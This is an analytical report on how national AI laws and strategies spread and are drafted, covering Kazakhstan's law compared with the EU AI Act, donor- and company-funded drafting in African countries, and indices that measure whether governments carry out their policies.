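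- The United States shares a growth-oriented cluster with Britain, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia.
- France and Germany are in a cluster that leans towards ethics and regulation, with Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Mexico.
- China is grouped with India, Japan, Estonia and Peru, whose strategies stress the economy and public services.
- Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, Cyprus and the United Arab Emirates touch only lightly on all eight themes.

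The same countries' legislation does not always match this grouping. Ethiopia and Brazil are in the American cluster, yet both have bills modelled on the EU AI Act. Peru is in China's cluster, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's running survey, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), lists its legislation among those the EU influenced. A country's strategy is therefore a poor guide to which statute it will copy. Antoine and Chalmers note that the United States' 2025 plan and 2026 legislative proposals would also fall in different places on their map.

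An earlier study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), did find clusters that match known models of governance. It also found that 60% of strategies included regulation among their objectives, a far higher share than in Faveri and Bhasin's count. The two studies defined their categories differently and covered different sets of documents, which probably explains the gap, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage. None of the three studies compares wording, so none can show that one government copied another. Showing that requires examining the individual articles of a law.

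### Kazakhstan's law next to the EU's

Kazakhstan is a good test because its AI law is short, binding and in force. The president signed it on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the version of the law on the website of the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, has 31 articles, compared with 113 in the EU AI Act.

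| | EU AI Act | Kazakhstan's law |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the risk levels | What the system is for | What happens if the system fails or stops |
| Who assigns the level | The Act lists high-risk uses, and providers can argue for an exception | The system's owner or holder |
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment for some systems; inspectors for all | An audit for "trusted" systems and critical infrastructure |
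| Supervisor | Authorities that can obtain data and source code and order corrections | The AI ministry, with general supervisory functions |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | About $1,700 |

Kazakhstan's bans resemble the EU's. They cover manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and using biometric data to sort people by race or political views in order to discriminate. Kazakhstan goes further than the EU on emotion recognition, requiring the person's consent everywhere, whereas the EU bans it only at work and in education. But Kazakhstan leaves out two EU restrictions on the police: the ban on using a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime, and the limits on live facial recognition in public places. Kazakhstan's bans on social scoring and emotion recognition also allow for exceptions in other laws.

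The definition of AI comes from a different source. It describes AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable to or better than a person's, which is close to the wording of Russia's national AI strategy as Tereschenko and Tokolov quote it.

The change to the risk levels can put a system in a lower category than it would have in the EU. The credit-scoring system that rejects applicants from one district far too often is high-risk in the EU because it decides on loans. A Kazakh lender instead has to consider what would happen if the system broke down, and could honestly answer that loans would be slower for a few days, which points to medium risk. A stricter reader might count biased output as a malfunction, but the lender makes that judgment. Rejected applicants do have some recourse, since users can request information about the data behind a decision and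 object to automated processing.

Most of the missing EU text is from the enforcement chapter. One clause gives the responsible ministry "control and supervisory" functions, but no article covers demanding documents, testing a system or ordering its withdrawal. Other laws may supply some of those powers. The ministry also picks the priority sectors for AI and decides who gets preferential access to state computing power, so it promotes the industry it supervises, as Ethiopia's AI Institute may do.

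Article 30, on liability, is a single sentence that refers to other laws. Parliament put the fines in the code of administrative offences, and EY (2025) lists two offences there:

- failing to tell people about AI-generated content that may mislead them
- failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if harm follows

Running a banned system is not by itself an offence on that list. The second offence also requires harm, so an inspector cannot fine anyone for a dangerous system that has not yet hurt someone. Fines range from $127.50 for an individual to $1,700 for a large company that offends twice within a year. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect a bank to lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine. They also note that the law does not define a developer, distributor or integrator, so it is hard to tell whether a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local firm that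 installed its model or the Kazakh owner should be held responsible for harm.

Kazakhstan has a ministry for AI, so a shortage of institutions cannot fully explain such light enforcement. The law's stated aims are to develop AI and encourage its use, and its drafters seem to have written the penalties to fit those aims.

Kazakhstan's AI law, the first binding one in the region, took its bans from the EU and its definition of AI from Russia. It apparently took very little from the CIS model law, which the region's own assembly had prepared and Kazakh parliamentarians had helped to approve. Kazakhstan's law has three risk levels instead of the model's four, and it leaves insurance voluntary, though the model's outline makes it compulsory. The model also names developers and producers as parties.

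### Other copies, near and distant

Malaysia's proposal keeps the EU's risk tiers but changes the test for the top tier, prohibited systems. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the government's consultation paper would prohibit any system developed or deployed "with an intent to cause harm". Systems that create a risk without such intent would be high-risk, with duties to assess, document and monitor. The EU bans social scoring whatever the motive, but Malaysia would apparently allow a well-intentioned scheme that met the high-risk duties. A crude program built to defraud people would fall under the AI ban as well as ordinary criminal law. This approach avoids a list of banned uses that would go out of date. But a regulator can examine what a system does much more easily than what its makers intended, and intent is even harder to prove when the makers are abroad.

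Ethiopia's draft proclamation devotes four articles to EU-style bans and sets out the AI Institute's regulatory powers. Its criminal sanctions make it look stricter than the EU Act, but they may also make it harder to enforce. A criminal conviction generally requires more proof than a fine, and gathering proof about an AI system requires technical staff that a low-capacity state lacks.

In 2023 Peru passed a short law to promote the use of AI, and a 2025 decree added the EU's distinction between prohibited and high-risk uses. Peru gave lead responsibility to the digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office, an existing body whose main work is to digitise the state. The 2023 law contains no penalties for misuse, so the decree relies on whatever sanctions other statutes provide.

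El Salvador's 2025 law promotes AI and is best known for creating a national agency to develop the sector. It fits only loosely in the lists of countries that follow the EU, where El Salvador often appears, including the one in Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, which summarizes an International Bar Association analysis. Viet Nam's law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, fits better because it has three risk levels, with providers classifying their own systems, as in Kazakhstan.

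Brazil and Chile have the closest copies among the larger Latin American countries. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill that would create a new authority to enforce it. Chile's lower house passed its bill in October 2025. The Latin American and Caribbean group in the Inter-Parliamentary Union (GRULAC, 2025) reports that Chile's drafters worked from a comparative study that covered both the EU model and UNESCO's Recommendation. By May 2026 neither bill had become law. Kazakhstan, Peru and El Salvador passed less detailed laws more quickly. This may be because a bill that creates a regulator with real powers gives ministries and companies more to fight over, though five countries are too few to prove it.

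The lawyers the International Bar Association consulted thought the EU model suited Latin America's legal habits, particularly in data protection. They also warned that the documentation, testing and incident reports it requires could strain regulators and small firms.

In April 2024, Bahrain's upper house approved a 38-article bill that would have each minister write AI rules for their own sector instead of creating a new regulator. According to the IPU, the bill was still with the lower house two years later.

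### General-purpose models

The copied laws have the least detail on the large models behind chatbots. The CIS outline has no article heading for them, and Kazakhstan's law has no separate duties for their makers. Richer countries have gone further, but in different ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty cover the same four functions in similar terms, with the same few international reference points, and differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, fifteen of them by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces.

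Defining the models a law covers by description instead of by a numerical threshold makes the rules hard to align. Two governments can agree on a number, but they may adopt identical descriptions and still disagree about whether a given model fits.

In July 2026, Russia's upper house approved a law covering AI models with at least a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Russia may have taken this threshold from the preamble to the EU AI Act, which uses the same figure as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The threshold is low for 2026, when models of that size run on a phone. The EU reserves its heaviest duties for models trained with far more computing power.

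ASEAN's guide takes the lightest approach to risk of the regional texts. One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law firm network, finds that the guide's low, medium and high risk categories may come partly from Europe, but that it does not ban any systems outright or define which are high-risk. An organisation works out its own category from the likelihood and severity of harm, using a template at the back of the guide.

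### When the original changes

An amendment to the EU AI Act binds all 27 member states directly, but a parliament outside the EU that copied the Act has to notice the amendment, decide whether to adopt it and, if so, pass a new law.

The EU substantially amended its AI Act within two years. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI built into products that already had safety rules from August 2027 to August 2028, because the technical standards were not ready. It also added a ban on apps for non-consensual sexual imagery.

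Kazakhstan's high-risk duties did not move. They have applied since January 2026, nearly two years ahead of the EU's, and Viet Nam's law took effect that March. Countries that borrowed the idea are now running ahead of the place they borrowed it from, which leaves them short of things they might have expected Europe to provide:

- **Standards.** Europe's are still unfinished, so inspectors elsewhere have no agreed checks to borrow.
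- **Suppliers' paperwork.** A foreign vendor that does not yet need an EU technical file has less reason to have one ready for a buyer in Almaty or Hanoi.
- **Precedent.** No European regulator has enforced the high-risk duties, so there are no decisions to consult on a doubtful case.

Unfinished European standards cause more problems for countries that copied more of the European law. Kazakhstan requires owners of AI systems to review their risks at least once a year, which they can do without a European standard. It left out most of the third-party assessment, the part that relies most on unfinished European work. Copying less therefore helps a state with few inspectors, whether or not its drafters intended that. The bills in Brazil and Chile follow the European law more closely and are more exposed, but legislators there can still change the dates before they vote.

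Model laws go out of date in the same way, and no one has to revise them. The CIS adopted its text in April 2025 and APHR published its own in February 2026, both before the Omnibus. A legislator who copies APHR's list of prohibited practices today will miss the EU's newest ban, though the draft has separate provisions for survivors of technology-facilitated violence. The African Union's strategy is further out of date. It points member states to the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation as examples of good practice. Canada's parliament never passed the Canadian act, and as Yilma and Wodajo observe, Britain had not formally introduced the regulation.

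Drafters can guard against some of this. A law can refer to a foreign list "as amended", which keeps it current but lets a foreign parliament decide what is illegal at home. It can also leave details to secondary rules, as Kazakhstan did with the list of documents that owners must keep and the criteria for what counts as an AI system. The ministry can change both without going back to parliament, so it could adopt the European standards when they appear or shorten the list of documents.

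## Who writes and pays for the drafts?

A ministry in a low-capacity state may have no staff free to turn a template into a national document, so a foreign agency, international body, foundation or company often provides money or staff. One of the best-documented examples of this donor-funded drafting is the work of GIZ, the German government's development agency. From 2019 to 2026, GIZ ran an AI programme called FAIR Forward in seven African and Asian countries. Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, who worked on the programme, credit it with supporting national AI strategies in Rwanda, Ghana and Kenya.

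### Rwanda, from request to approval

Rwanda's ICT ministry made an official request for a national AI policy in early 2020. Anthony, Govender and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Policy Playbook*, set out what followed:

1. Drafting began in July 2020 under three bodies: the ministry, the national utilities regulator (RURA) and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a policy centre in Kigali that the ministry and the World Economic Forum launched that year.
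2. From September 2020 to June 2021, the drafters ran workshops and surveys and interviewed more than 35 people active in Rwandan AI.
3. They had a complete draft in July 2021.
4. Sector ministries and others went through it in validation workshops between June and September 2022.
5. The drafters finished the text that October.
6. The cabinet approved it on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*.

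The whole process took just over three years, and writing the first draft took only one of them.

Germany's development ministry paid for FAIR Forward, which brought in The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises on AI governance, as a consultant. It is less clear who chose the consultant. *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020), a session description for the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum, states that the Rwandan government engaged The Future Society "with implementation by GIZ", so the choice was shared, at least formally.

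The Future Society had already analysed national AI strategies with a World Bank partnership and was starting to advise governments in poorer countries. It later worked for GIZ in Ghana, using almost the same method: desk research, workshops, interviews, an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and a review of other countries' AI policies for ideas. A consultant's working method can thus serve as a template across countries, even if no two of the resulting texts share a sentence.

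The consultant may also write the draft. FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* describes a large, unnamed African country where GIZ hired a contractor to run the consultation and write the strategy in close coordination with the ministry. GIZ's staff advise donors to stay in the background, because a policy that looks foreign loses legitimacy at home. That advice protects national ownership, but it could also keep citizens from knowing who wrote the policy. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation avoided this problem by naming GIZ, The Future Society and the Kigali centre in the opening summary of *The National AI Policy* (2023).

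More than 120 people took part in eight workshops. Six were validation workshops with the public sector, and only two brought different groups together. Anthony and colleagues list ministries, companies and academics as the main participants. They do not mention campaigners, trade unions or consumer groups, who are most likely to ask for a regulator with powers.

The Kigali centre had a stake in the policy it helped to write. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* lists several jobs the policy gave the centre, including producing an annual AI readiness index, studying whether a data-sharing platform was feasible and writing guidance for public bodies that buy AI. The centre has since become the host of an AI hub, for which the Gates Foundation committed $7.5 million, according to the ministry's *TechHub Chronicles* (2025). An organisation that receives work under a plan it helps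 to write has a reason to prefer a plan with plenty of that work. An innocent explanation is that in a small country, the few people who know a subject well enough to write the plan may be the only ones able to carry it out.

GIZ also had its own goals. One of FAIR Forward's success indicators was that three partner countries would take up, in their national policy debates, a framework "built on European and international premises", such as transparency and data protection. GIZ's staff describe their role in the unnamed country as neutral facilitation and say they were open about their values. Few Rwandans would probably object to data protection, but a funder that counts the spread of European premises as success is not neutral about what the text contains.

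The resulting policy was more concrete than most strategies. Its five-year plan gave each of 73 activities a responsible body, a budget and a timetable, though the ministry's published version omits the budgets. RURA, an existing regulator, wrote ethical guidelines to accompany the policy, and one of the 14 main recommendations is to strengthen regulators' ability to understand AI. The policy also proposed a new Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, which would coordinate, promote and monitor the plan, but these tasks would not make it a technical regulator.

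The plan runs to the 2027/28 financial year, but the donor that paid for the text ended its FAIR Forward programme in 2026, with about two years of the plan left.

### How long the same process takes elsewhere

Anthony and colleagues advise governments to allow at least 12 months for drafting, nine for validation and six for approval, 27 months in all. The timelines in the three countries where GIZ supported a strategy differ widely from that advice and from one another.

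| | Rwanda | Ghana | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting starts | July 2020 | February 2022 | April 2024 |
| First full draft | July 2021 | June 2022 | January 2025 |
| Approval or launch | April 2023 | February 2026 | Spring 2025 |
| Foreign public funders or supporters | Germany | Germany, later Britain | EU, Germany, Britain, Canada |

Kenya was quickest, but it had a head start. GIZ had already paid for a guide for AI practitioners there in 2023, and a government working group was reviewing the country's digital laws and institutions. About 70 people attended the strategy's opening meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*. The strategy had unusually many funders. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya National AI Strategy* credits the EU and Germany, and Anthony and colleagues add Canada's development research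 centre and Britain's foreign ministry.

Drafters finished Ghana's AI strategy in October 2022, but the cabinet approved it more than three years later, after the minister had promised a review to make it "fit for purpose". FAIR Forward's staff report that adoption mostly depended on factors outside the technical work, such as an event that gave a government a reason to announce something. Funders have little control over when a cabinet adopts a draft they paid for.

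Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects. Drafters in Rwanda and Ghana finished their texts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy six months later, while Ghana's review gave it a chance to update its text.

Countries also learn from one another, usually with donor funding. Officials from Rwanda and Ghana held a joint workshop in February 2022, the month Ghana began drafting. Senegal developed its strategy between June and July 2023, and a delegation from its ministry, universities and companies then went to Kigali to study Rwanda's policy. An African Union–EU project arranged the trip, according to D4D Hub's *Implementing a national AI policy*.

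### Zimbabwe: a foundation, UNESCO and no budget

A US foundation funded Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy, UNESCO provided technical assistance, and the government launched the strategy on 14 March 2026, according to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*. The article does not name the foundation. The Patrick McGovern Foundation is an obvious candidate because it funds UNESCO's readiness assessments (RAM), but this is a guess.

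Zimbabwe seems to have completed the last stage of drafting quickly. Five months before the launch, Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) listed Zimbabwe, Namibia and Botswana among the countries still drafting, where discussions were "largely conceptual and fragmented across ministries". The survey may have missed a text that was nearly ready. Tech Labari also observed that progress at that stage often depends on donor partnerships.

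Zimbabwe's strategy promises "computational sovereignty" (national control over computing power) and "strategic technology alliances" with foreign partners. Just Security reports that it has no itemised budget and no Zimbabwean funding, in a country where 60% of people have no internet access. Rwanda's 73 costed activities at least give its finance ministry specific proposals to accept or refuse. When a strategy is unfunded, the next funder decides what happens first and will naturally pick the parts that suit its own programme.

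### Japan's playbook and the Tony Blair Institute

Some outside organisations help a government carry out a strategy it already has. JICA, Japan's development agency, does this with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Their public template, *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026), divides a national AI strategy into five pillars, covering policy and partnerships, competitiveness, skills and finance, infrastructure, and safety and governance. It draws on JICA's work in Egypt, Vietnam, Indonesia and India.

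Egypt already had an AI strategy from 2019 and needed a way to act on it. In 2024, the communications ministry and JICA started with a list of more than 100 possible AI projects, cut it to 11 and then chose four:

- software that helps radiologists in public hospitals to detect cancer and heart disease
- forecasting for the electricity grid
- a controlled environment for testing AI systems
- a national centre for talent, computing and research

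The playbook lists eight criteria for the two rounds of selection. Three concern JICA rather than Egypt: "JICA's areas of excellence", fit with JICA's current work in the country, and fit with its AI capabilities worldwide. A project that Egypt needed badly but Japan had no experience of would have scored poorly, though any donor has to consider what it does well before it spends money.

The governance pillar covers whether a country needs new AI laws, how strictly to enforce them, how to match international norms, and where to get testing tools. The text also raises the choice between a new regulator and an existing one, but gives no guidance there on how many inspectors the regulator would need or who would pay them.

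Other funders are equally open about their interests. The Canadian development research centre, one of the supporters of Kenya's strategy, wrote in a policy paper that research in Africa "also builds a stronger future partner for Canada", according to TechCabal's *How foreign governments and Big Tech are racing to shape Africa's AI*.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's organisation, advises governments in at least 45 countries. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. The article draws on interviews with 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymous, and on public documents and files obtained under freedom of information law. Some of those interviewed described joint retreats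 with Oracle and work that felt like "tech sales". One recalled that Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". According to its accounts, the institute offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked in during 2020, and to more than four in five during 2022.

The institute denies that it promotes Oracle or any other supplier. It says that it and Oracle are separate organisations and that governments alone choose their technology.

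Only one example in the article concerns the writing of an AI policy. In 2020, institute staff worked on a draft for Ethiopia that proposed testing self-driving cars there, partly because of the country's "ideal terrain variations". A comment in the margin questioned the idea. The example is good evidence that the draft had little to do with the needs of a country then close to civil war, but poor evidence of Ellison's influence, because the large donations began only the following year. The Ethiopian cabinet endorsed an AI policy in 2024, and nothing in the article connects it to the draft.

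Rwanda's experience weighs against claims that such advice captures a government. In 2021, after the institute had worked there for years, the government was still free to look for an alternative to Oracle. It sought bids for a new database system, complaining of the "very high cost" of Oracle's support and licences.

### Nigeria and the $2.1 million

Companies came closest to the drafting in Nigeria, which launched its strategy in April 2025. The strategy describes itself as "consistent with" and "guided" by *AI Sprinters*, a Google report on how emerging economies can adopt AI. The report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", under which public bodies would by default use rented computing services, which Google sells. Meta, Microsoft and Google also helped to create the workshop that fed into the strategy. The Just Security article reports all of this and interprets it as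 a sign of corporate capture.

The article does not show that Nigeria adopted the cloud-first recommendation, or that any company wrote a passage of the strategy. A government can cite a report for one idea and ignore another. Even so, it is odd for a state to name a supplier's report as its guide in a document meant to set its policy towards that supplier.

Some articles go further and say that Google paid for the strategy with a $2.1 million grant. That is wrong, or at least unsupported. In Balogun's *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Google's director for West Africa announces the money from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and names the five organisations that will spend it:

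| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FATE Foundation and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences | An advanced AI curriculum in universities |
| African Technology Forum | A training camp and competition for AI developers |
| Junior Achievement Africa | Online safety lessons for young people, parents and teachers |
| CyberSafe Foundation | Cybersecurity help for public institutions |

The grant does not pay for drafting. Google presents it as support for an existing strategy, and Just Security also describes it as money for implementation. Neither says who paid to write the strategy.

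The grant still modestly serves Google's interests. The online safety lessons use Google's own curriculum, and students and officials who learn from a company's materials may come to prefer its products. But this is ordinary corporate philanthropy, which is much less serious than buying a government's policy. The citation and the workshop are stronger evidence of influence, though no price has been published for either.

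### Is it a conflict of interest?

An article in Just Security argues that people rarely ask whether technology companies have a conflict of interest when they help to write African AI policy, because everyone describes the companies as partners in development. People would at least ask that question, it argues, if a bank helped to write the rules for banks. Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems", without making clear that foreign companies processing Nigerians' data must obey the country's data protection law. The African Union's strategy puts foreign technology companies beside governments in a category called "Development Partners".

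The author also objects that "development" is too vague to settle a dispute. Someone who thinks low-paid data labelling exploits Kenyan workers and someone who thinks it creates jobs can both appeal to it. The author wants strategies to name specific harms and duties, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and independent safety audits of content moderation. These recommendations are also addressed to the agencies that fund and co-write the strategies, which is sensible because those agencies can put such conditions in a consultant's contract.

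Defenders of outside help have several replies.

Local specialists are scarce. Dubey and colleagues write that Ghana lacked a reliable pool of experts when FAIR Forward began there. Without outside help, a government may end up with no strategy, or a worse one. This is a good reason to hire a consultant, but it does not explain why a company that sells to the state should help run the workshop. Scarcity also makes the conflict of interest worse, because a ministry with no specialists will struggle to notice when advice is self-serving.

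Governments ask for help with drafting. Rwanda's ministry requested its policy, and GIZ's staff write that they were asked to help write others. These requests counter the charge that donors impose the texts, but they reveal little about the contents. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies may be happy to give those companies a say.

Officials now advise one another through the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which around 20 officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana launched in Cape Town in March 2022. Indonesia joined in 2024. Telangana provides the best evidence that such a network can follow local priorities. Its officials chose to work on buying AI because their existing rules for IT purchases did not cover AI's particular risks. They then held a workshop with more than a dozen departments and drafted guidelines covering the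 process from the first assessment of a problem to testing after purchase.

The network depends on donors, though. It grew out of a GIZ training programme, and BMZ Digital.Global's *A collective voice for responsible and open AI* confirms that the German development ministry funds it. The network's playbook draws on interviews with officials in the member countries, but six of its seven listed authors are from GIZ's programme and the other is from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. GIZ expected to build the network in two years but found that the most useful exchanges came after three to five. Indonesian and Indian officials held their first such exchange in the fifth year.

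The list of lessons published by GIZ, a donor, is the most useful of these replies, partly because GIZ concedes much of the case against donor-funded drafting. In one "major AI policy strategy", companies had money and organised lobbying, while civil society groups lacked the funds and technical knowledge to keep up. The organisers did too little to reach those groups, and the resulting text reflected the imbalance. GIZ's staff conclude that funders should pay civil society groups to take part, because an open invitation is not enough. They also write that carrying out a policy matters more than writing one, and that some strategies serve mainly to signal awareness of technology.

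The conflict-of-interest charge is strongest against companies, because a future AI law would bind them, whereas a Rwandan regulator will not inspect a donor such as GIZ. A donor's bias is more likely to show in the topics it favours and the partners it brings in, and a ministry can correct for that if it knows who paid. Disclosure is a weaker remedy for company involvement. Nigeria's strategy openly cites Google's report, but readers cannot tell from the citation alone how much the report shaped the text.

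### South Africa's withdrawn draft

A government that writes its own policy avoids some of these problems, but it still needs people who can check the text. In April 2026, South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Within weeks, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. Malatsi wrote that someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without verifying them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He promised consequences for those responsible and gave no date for a new version.

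The draft was ambitious about oversight. It proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, an AI Regulatory Authority and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). Semafor saw the episode as raising questions about the state's ability to regulate AI. Checking that a cited article exists takes a few minutes and no technical training, so this was a failure of supervision. A department that misses such an error in its own document would probably struggle with a supplier's 300-page safety file. However, the errors came to light during the public comment period, which exists to catch such problems, and the minister admitted them publicly.

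South Africa had some foreign help with its draft AI policy. Dubey and colleagues write that GIZ supported an assessment of the country's AI maturity and took part in developing recommendations for a national strategy, and that both provided "a foundation" for the draft. Their report, dated a month after the draft was withdrawn, still describes it as about to go to parliament. The published accounts do not mention a foreign consultant in the final writing. South Africa is much richer than Rwanda and has universities and a space agency that already work on AI, yet Rwanda's donor-funded text went through six validation workshops and reached its cabinet without a comparable scandal. Capacity is therefore better judged by whether anyone in the ministry has read the draft closely enough to find what is wrong with it than by who wrote it.

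## What happens after a government adopts the document?

Few governments have to withdraw an AI policy, as South Africa did. Most publish the text, hold a launch and start carrying it out. Outsiders find implementation much harder to follow than the earlier stages, because newspapers cover launches but rarely report on unfilled posts.

The broadest evidence comes from *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries and territories. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, runs the index and recruited a researcher for each country. The researchers answered questionnaires of up to 382 questions, using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and a second team checked their answers. The researchers found 376 "frameworks", meaning laws, policies, strategies and guidelines, and 828 government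 initiatives.

### Documents, and action on them

The index divides AI policy into 17 areas, such as children's rights, safety and the purchase of AI by public bodies. Each area that a country's adopted framework addresses counts as one case, so a broad strategy can produce a dozen cases and a strict but narrow law only one.

By this count, 78% of cases in the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. The researchers also looked for any government action to carry each framework out. They found some in 45% of cases in the Global South, 66% in the Global North and 55% worldwide. (The index follows a UN classification that puts 98 of the 135 countries in the Global South.)

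These percentages leave out the areas where a country has no framework at all, which in the poorest regions is most of them.

| Region | Countries | Binding framework | Non-binding framework | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Caribbean | 8 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Middle East | 10 | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 8% | 32% | 59% |
| South and Central America | 14 | 15% | 29% | 56% |
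| Europe | 32 | 46% | 26% | 29% |

Africa's 5% amounts to about 31 binding cases across 39 countries, or fewer than one per country. The Middle East is the clearest example of governments writing many documents but making very few binding commitments.

The 45% figure also reflects a low bar, because a single workshop counts as action. Adams and colleagues sorted 691 activities in the 104 countries with at least one framework in force, and the most common kinds were training courses, workshops and operational programmes. The table compares training with the activities that come closer to supervision.

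| Activity | Countries where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | 22 |
| Advisory processes with several kinds of participant | 16 |

Training is useful, and a regulator needs trained people. But a ministry can run a two-day course with a donor's trainers and a hotel conference room, while an oversight body needs a budget every year and a law that lets it ask awkward questions. The 28 is probably a high estimate of technical regulators, since the researchers recorded whether a body existed and not whether it had anyone able to test a system. (Elsewhere the same report gives the number as 29.)

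Transparency is the area that most countries cover, at 58%, but in 60% of those cases the researchers found no sign that the government had acted on its own text.

Chowdhury and Das cite a similar result from the AGILE Index, which puts high-income countries more than 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in their ability to implement regulation. But the index leaves out most low-capacity states, so it is of little use for assessing them.

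### Nine gains out of 76

Adams and colleagues also compared this edition with the first, from 2024. Framework coverage in the Global South had grown quickly, from an average of 2.5 areas per country to 4.7, but enforceable protection had not. Of 76 "enforceability gains" between the two editions, 67 were in the Global North and nine in the Global South.

EU law, mainly the AI Act, accounts for 51 of the 67. Without it, the count is 16 for the Global North and nine for the Global South, though the North has only 37 countries in the index and the South has 98.

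The figure of nine cannot include every new binding rule, because Peru's 2025 decree alone imposes binding duties in 13 of the 17 areas, the widest coverage of any country in the Global South. The figure may count only areas that moved from soft law to binding law. In that case, it would leave out any country that passed a statute without having soft law first, and the true number of new protections in the Global South would be higher than nine.

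The European total, by contrast, includes some protections that do not yet apply. The researchers accepted the AI Act as binding in all 21 EU countries they assessed, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems.

Several countries in the Global South bind AI users through broader statutes, so a search limited to AI acts will miss these rules. The Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code of 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court, and it requires risk assessments for AI systems. Ethiopia's data protection law of 2024 lets people contest decisions made solely by a machine and ask for a human to step in.

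### What the index cannot show

Adams and colleagues could count only what was public, so a government that issues a press release for every workshop looks busier than one that publishes little. They describe the result as a measure of publicly verifiable conditions, not a full account of a country's AI activity.

The evidence also stops at the end of September 2025, before Kazakhstan's and Viet Nam's AI laws, Zimbabwe's strategy and Bangladesh's policy. The next edition will cover the period up to September 2027, so until it comes out, the index's assessment of Kazakhstan will not reflect the country's AI law.

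The index takes some of its values and policy areas from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is also the basis of the RAM. A country that follows UNESCO's advice and writes a strategy on its themes will therefore have text in more of the 17 areas. A country that regulates AI through existing banking and medical rules could score lower, even if its inspectors are stricter.

The main funders of the work were Canada's development research centre and Britain's foreign ministry, which both supported Kenya's AI strategy. The Inter-American Development Bank also contributed. The president of the Patrick McGovern Foundation, which funds UNESCO assessments, wrote one of the two forewords. Any resulting bias should favour donor-funded strategies, but the findings are unfavourable to them, so the funding is a minor concern here.

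The overall scores are less reliable than the counts because only 60% of a score comes from AI policy. Another 30% comes from general conditions such as the rule of law and the affordability of phones and computers, and the remaining 10% comes from civil society. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but still received 18.6 out of 100 overall, close to Bangladesh's 19.6.

The biggest gap is on the four questions that separate oversight from paper compliance. The index partly covers the first two, whether there is a named body and whether it can compel information. It does not publish counts of investigations, orders or fines, or any information on whether a company or ministry changed its conduct. Since a workshop is enough to count as implementation, the share of cases with real oversight is probably well below 45%.

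### A score out of 24 for African governments

Column, a British media and research firm, took a different approach in its October 2025 review of African AI policy, which Tech Labari hosts on its website. The authors, Mo Shehu and Gideon Onunwa, read each government's documents and announcements and scored it on twelve criteria, for a maximum of 24 points. The criteria fall into four groups of three:

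- **Policy design:** a finished strategy, specific goals and an institution in charge
- **Implementation capacity:** a budget, broad participation and projects under way
- **Governance and accountability:** legal frameworks, ethics and monitoring
- **External engagement:** regional work, international work and foreign investment in AI

The review scores 24 countries, although the summary lists the number as 20. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20 points each, Ghana got 17, Rwanda got 16, and Botswana scored lowest with 3.

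Shehu and Onunwa concluded that binding AI laws were "absent everywhere", though they mention a narrow exception in Mauritius, where rules from 2021 cover automated investment advice. They also found that few governments had multi-year budgets, and fewer still had a way to report progress. About 35 African countries have data protection laws, but the Republic of Congo has no working authority to apply its own.

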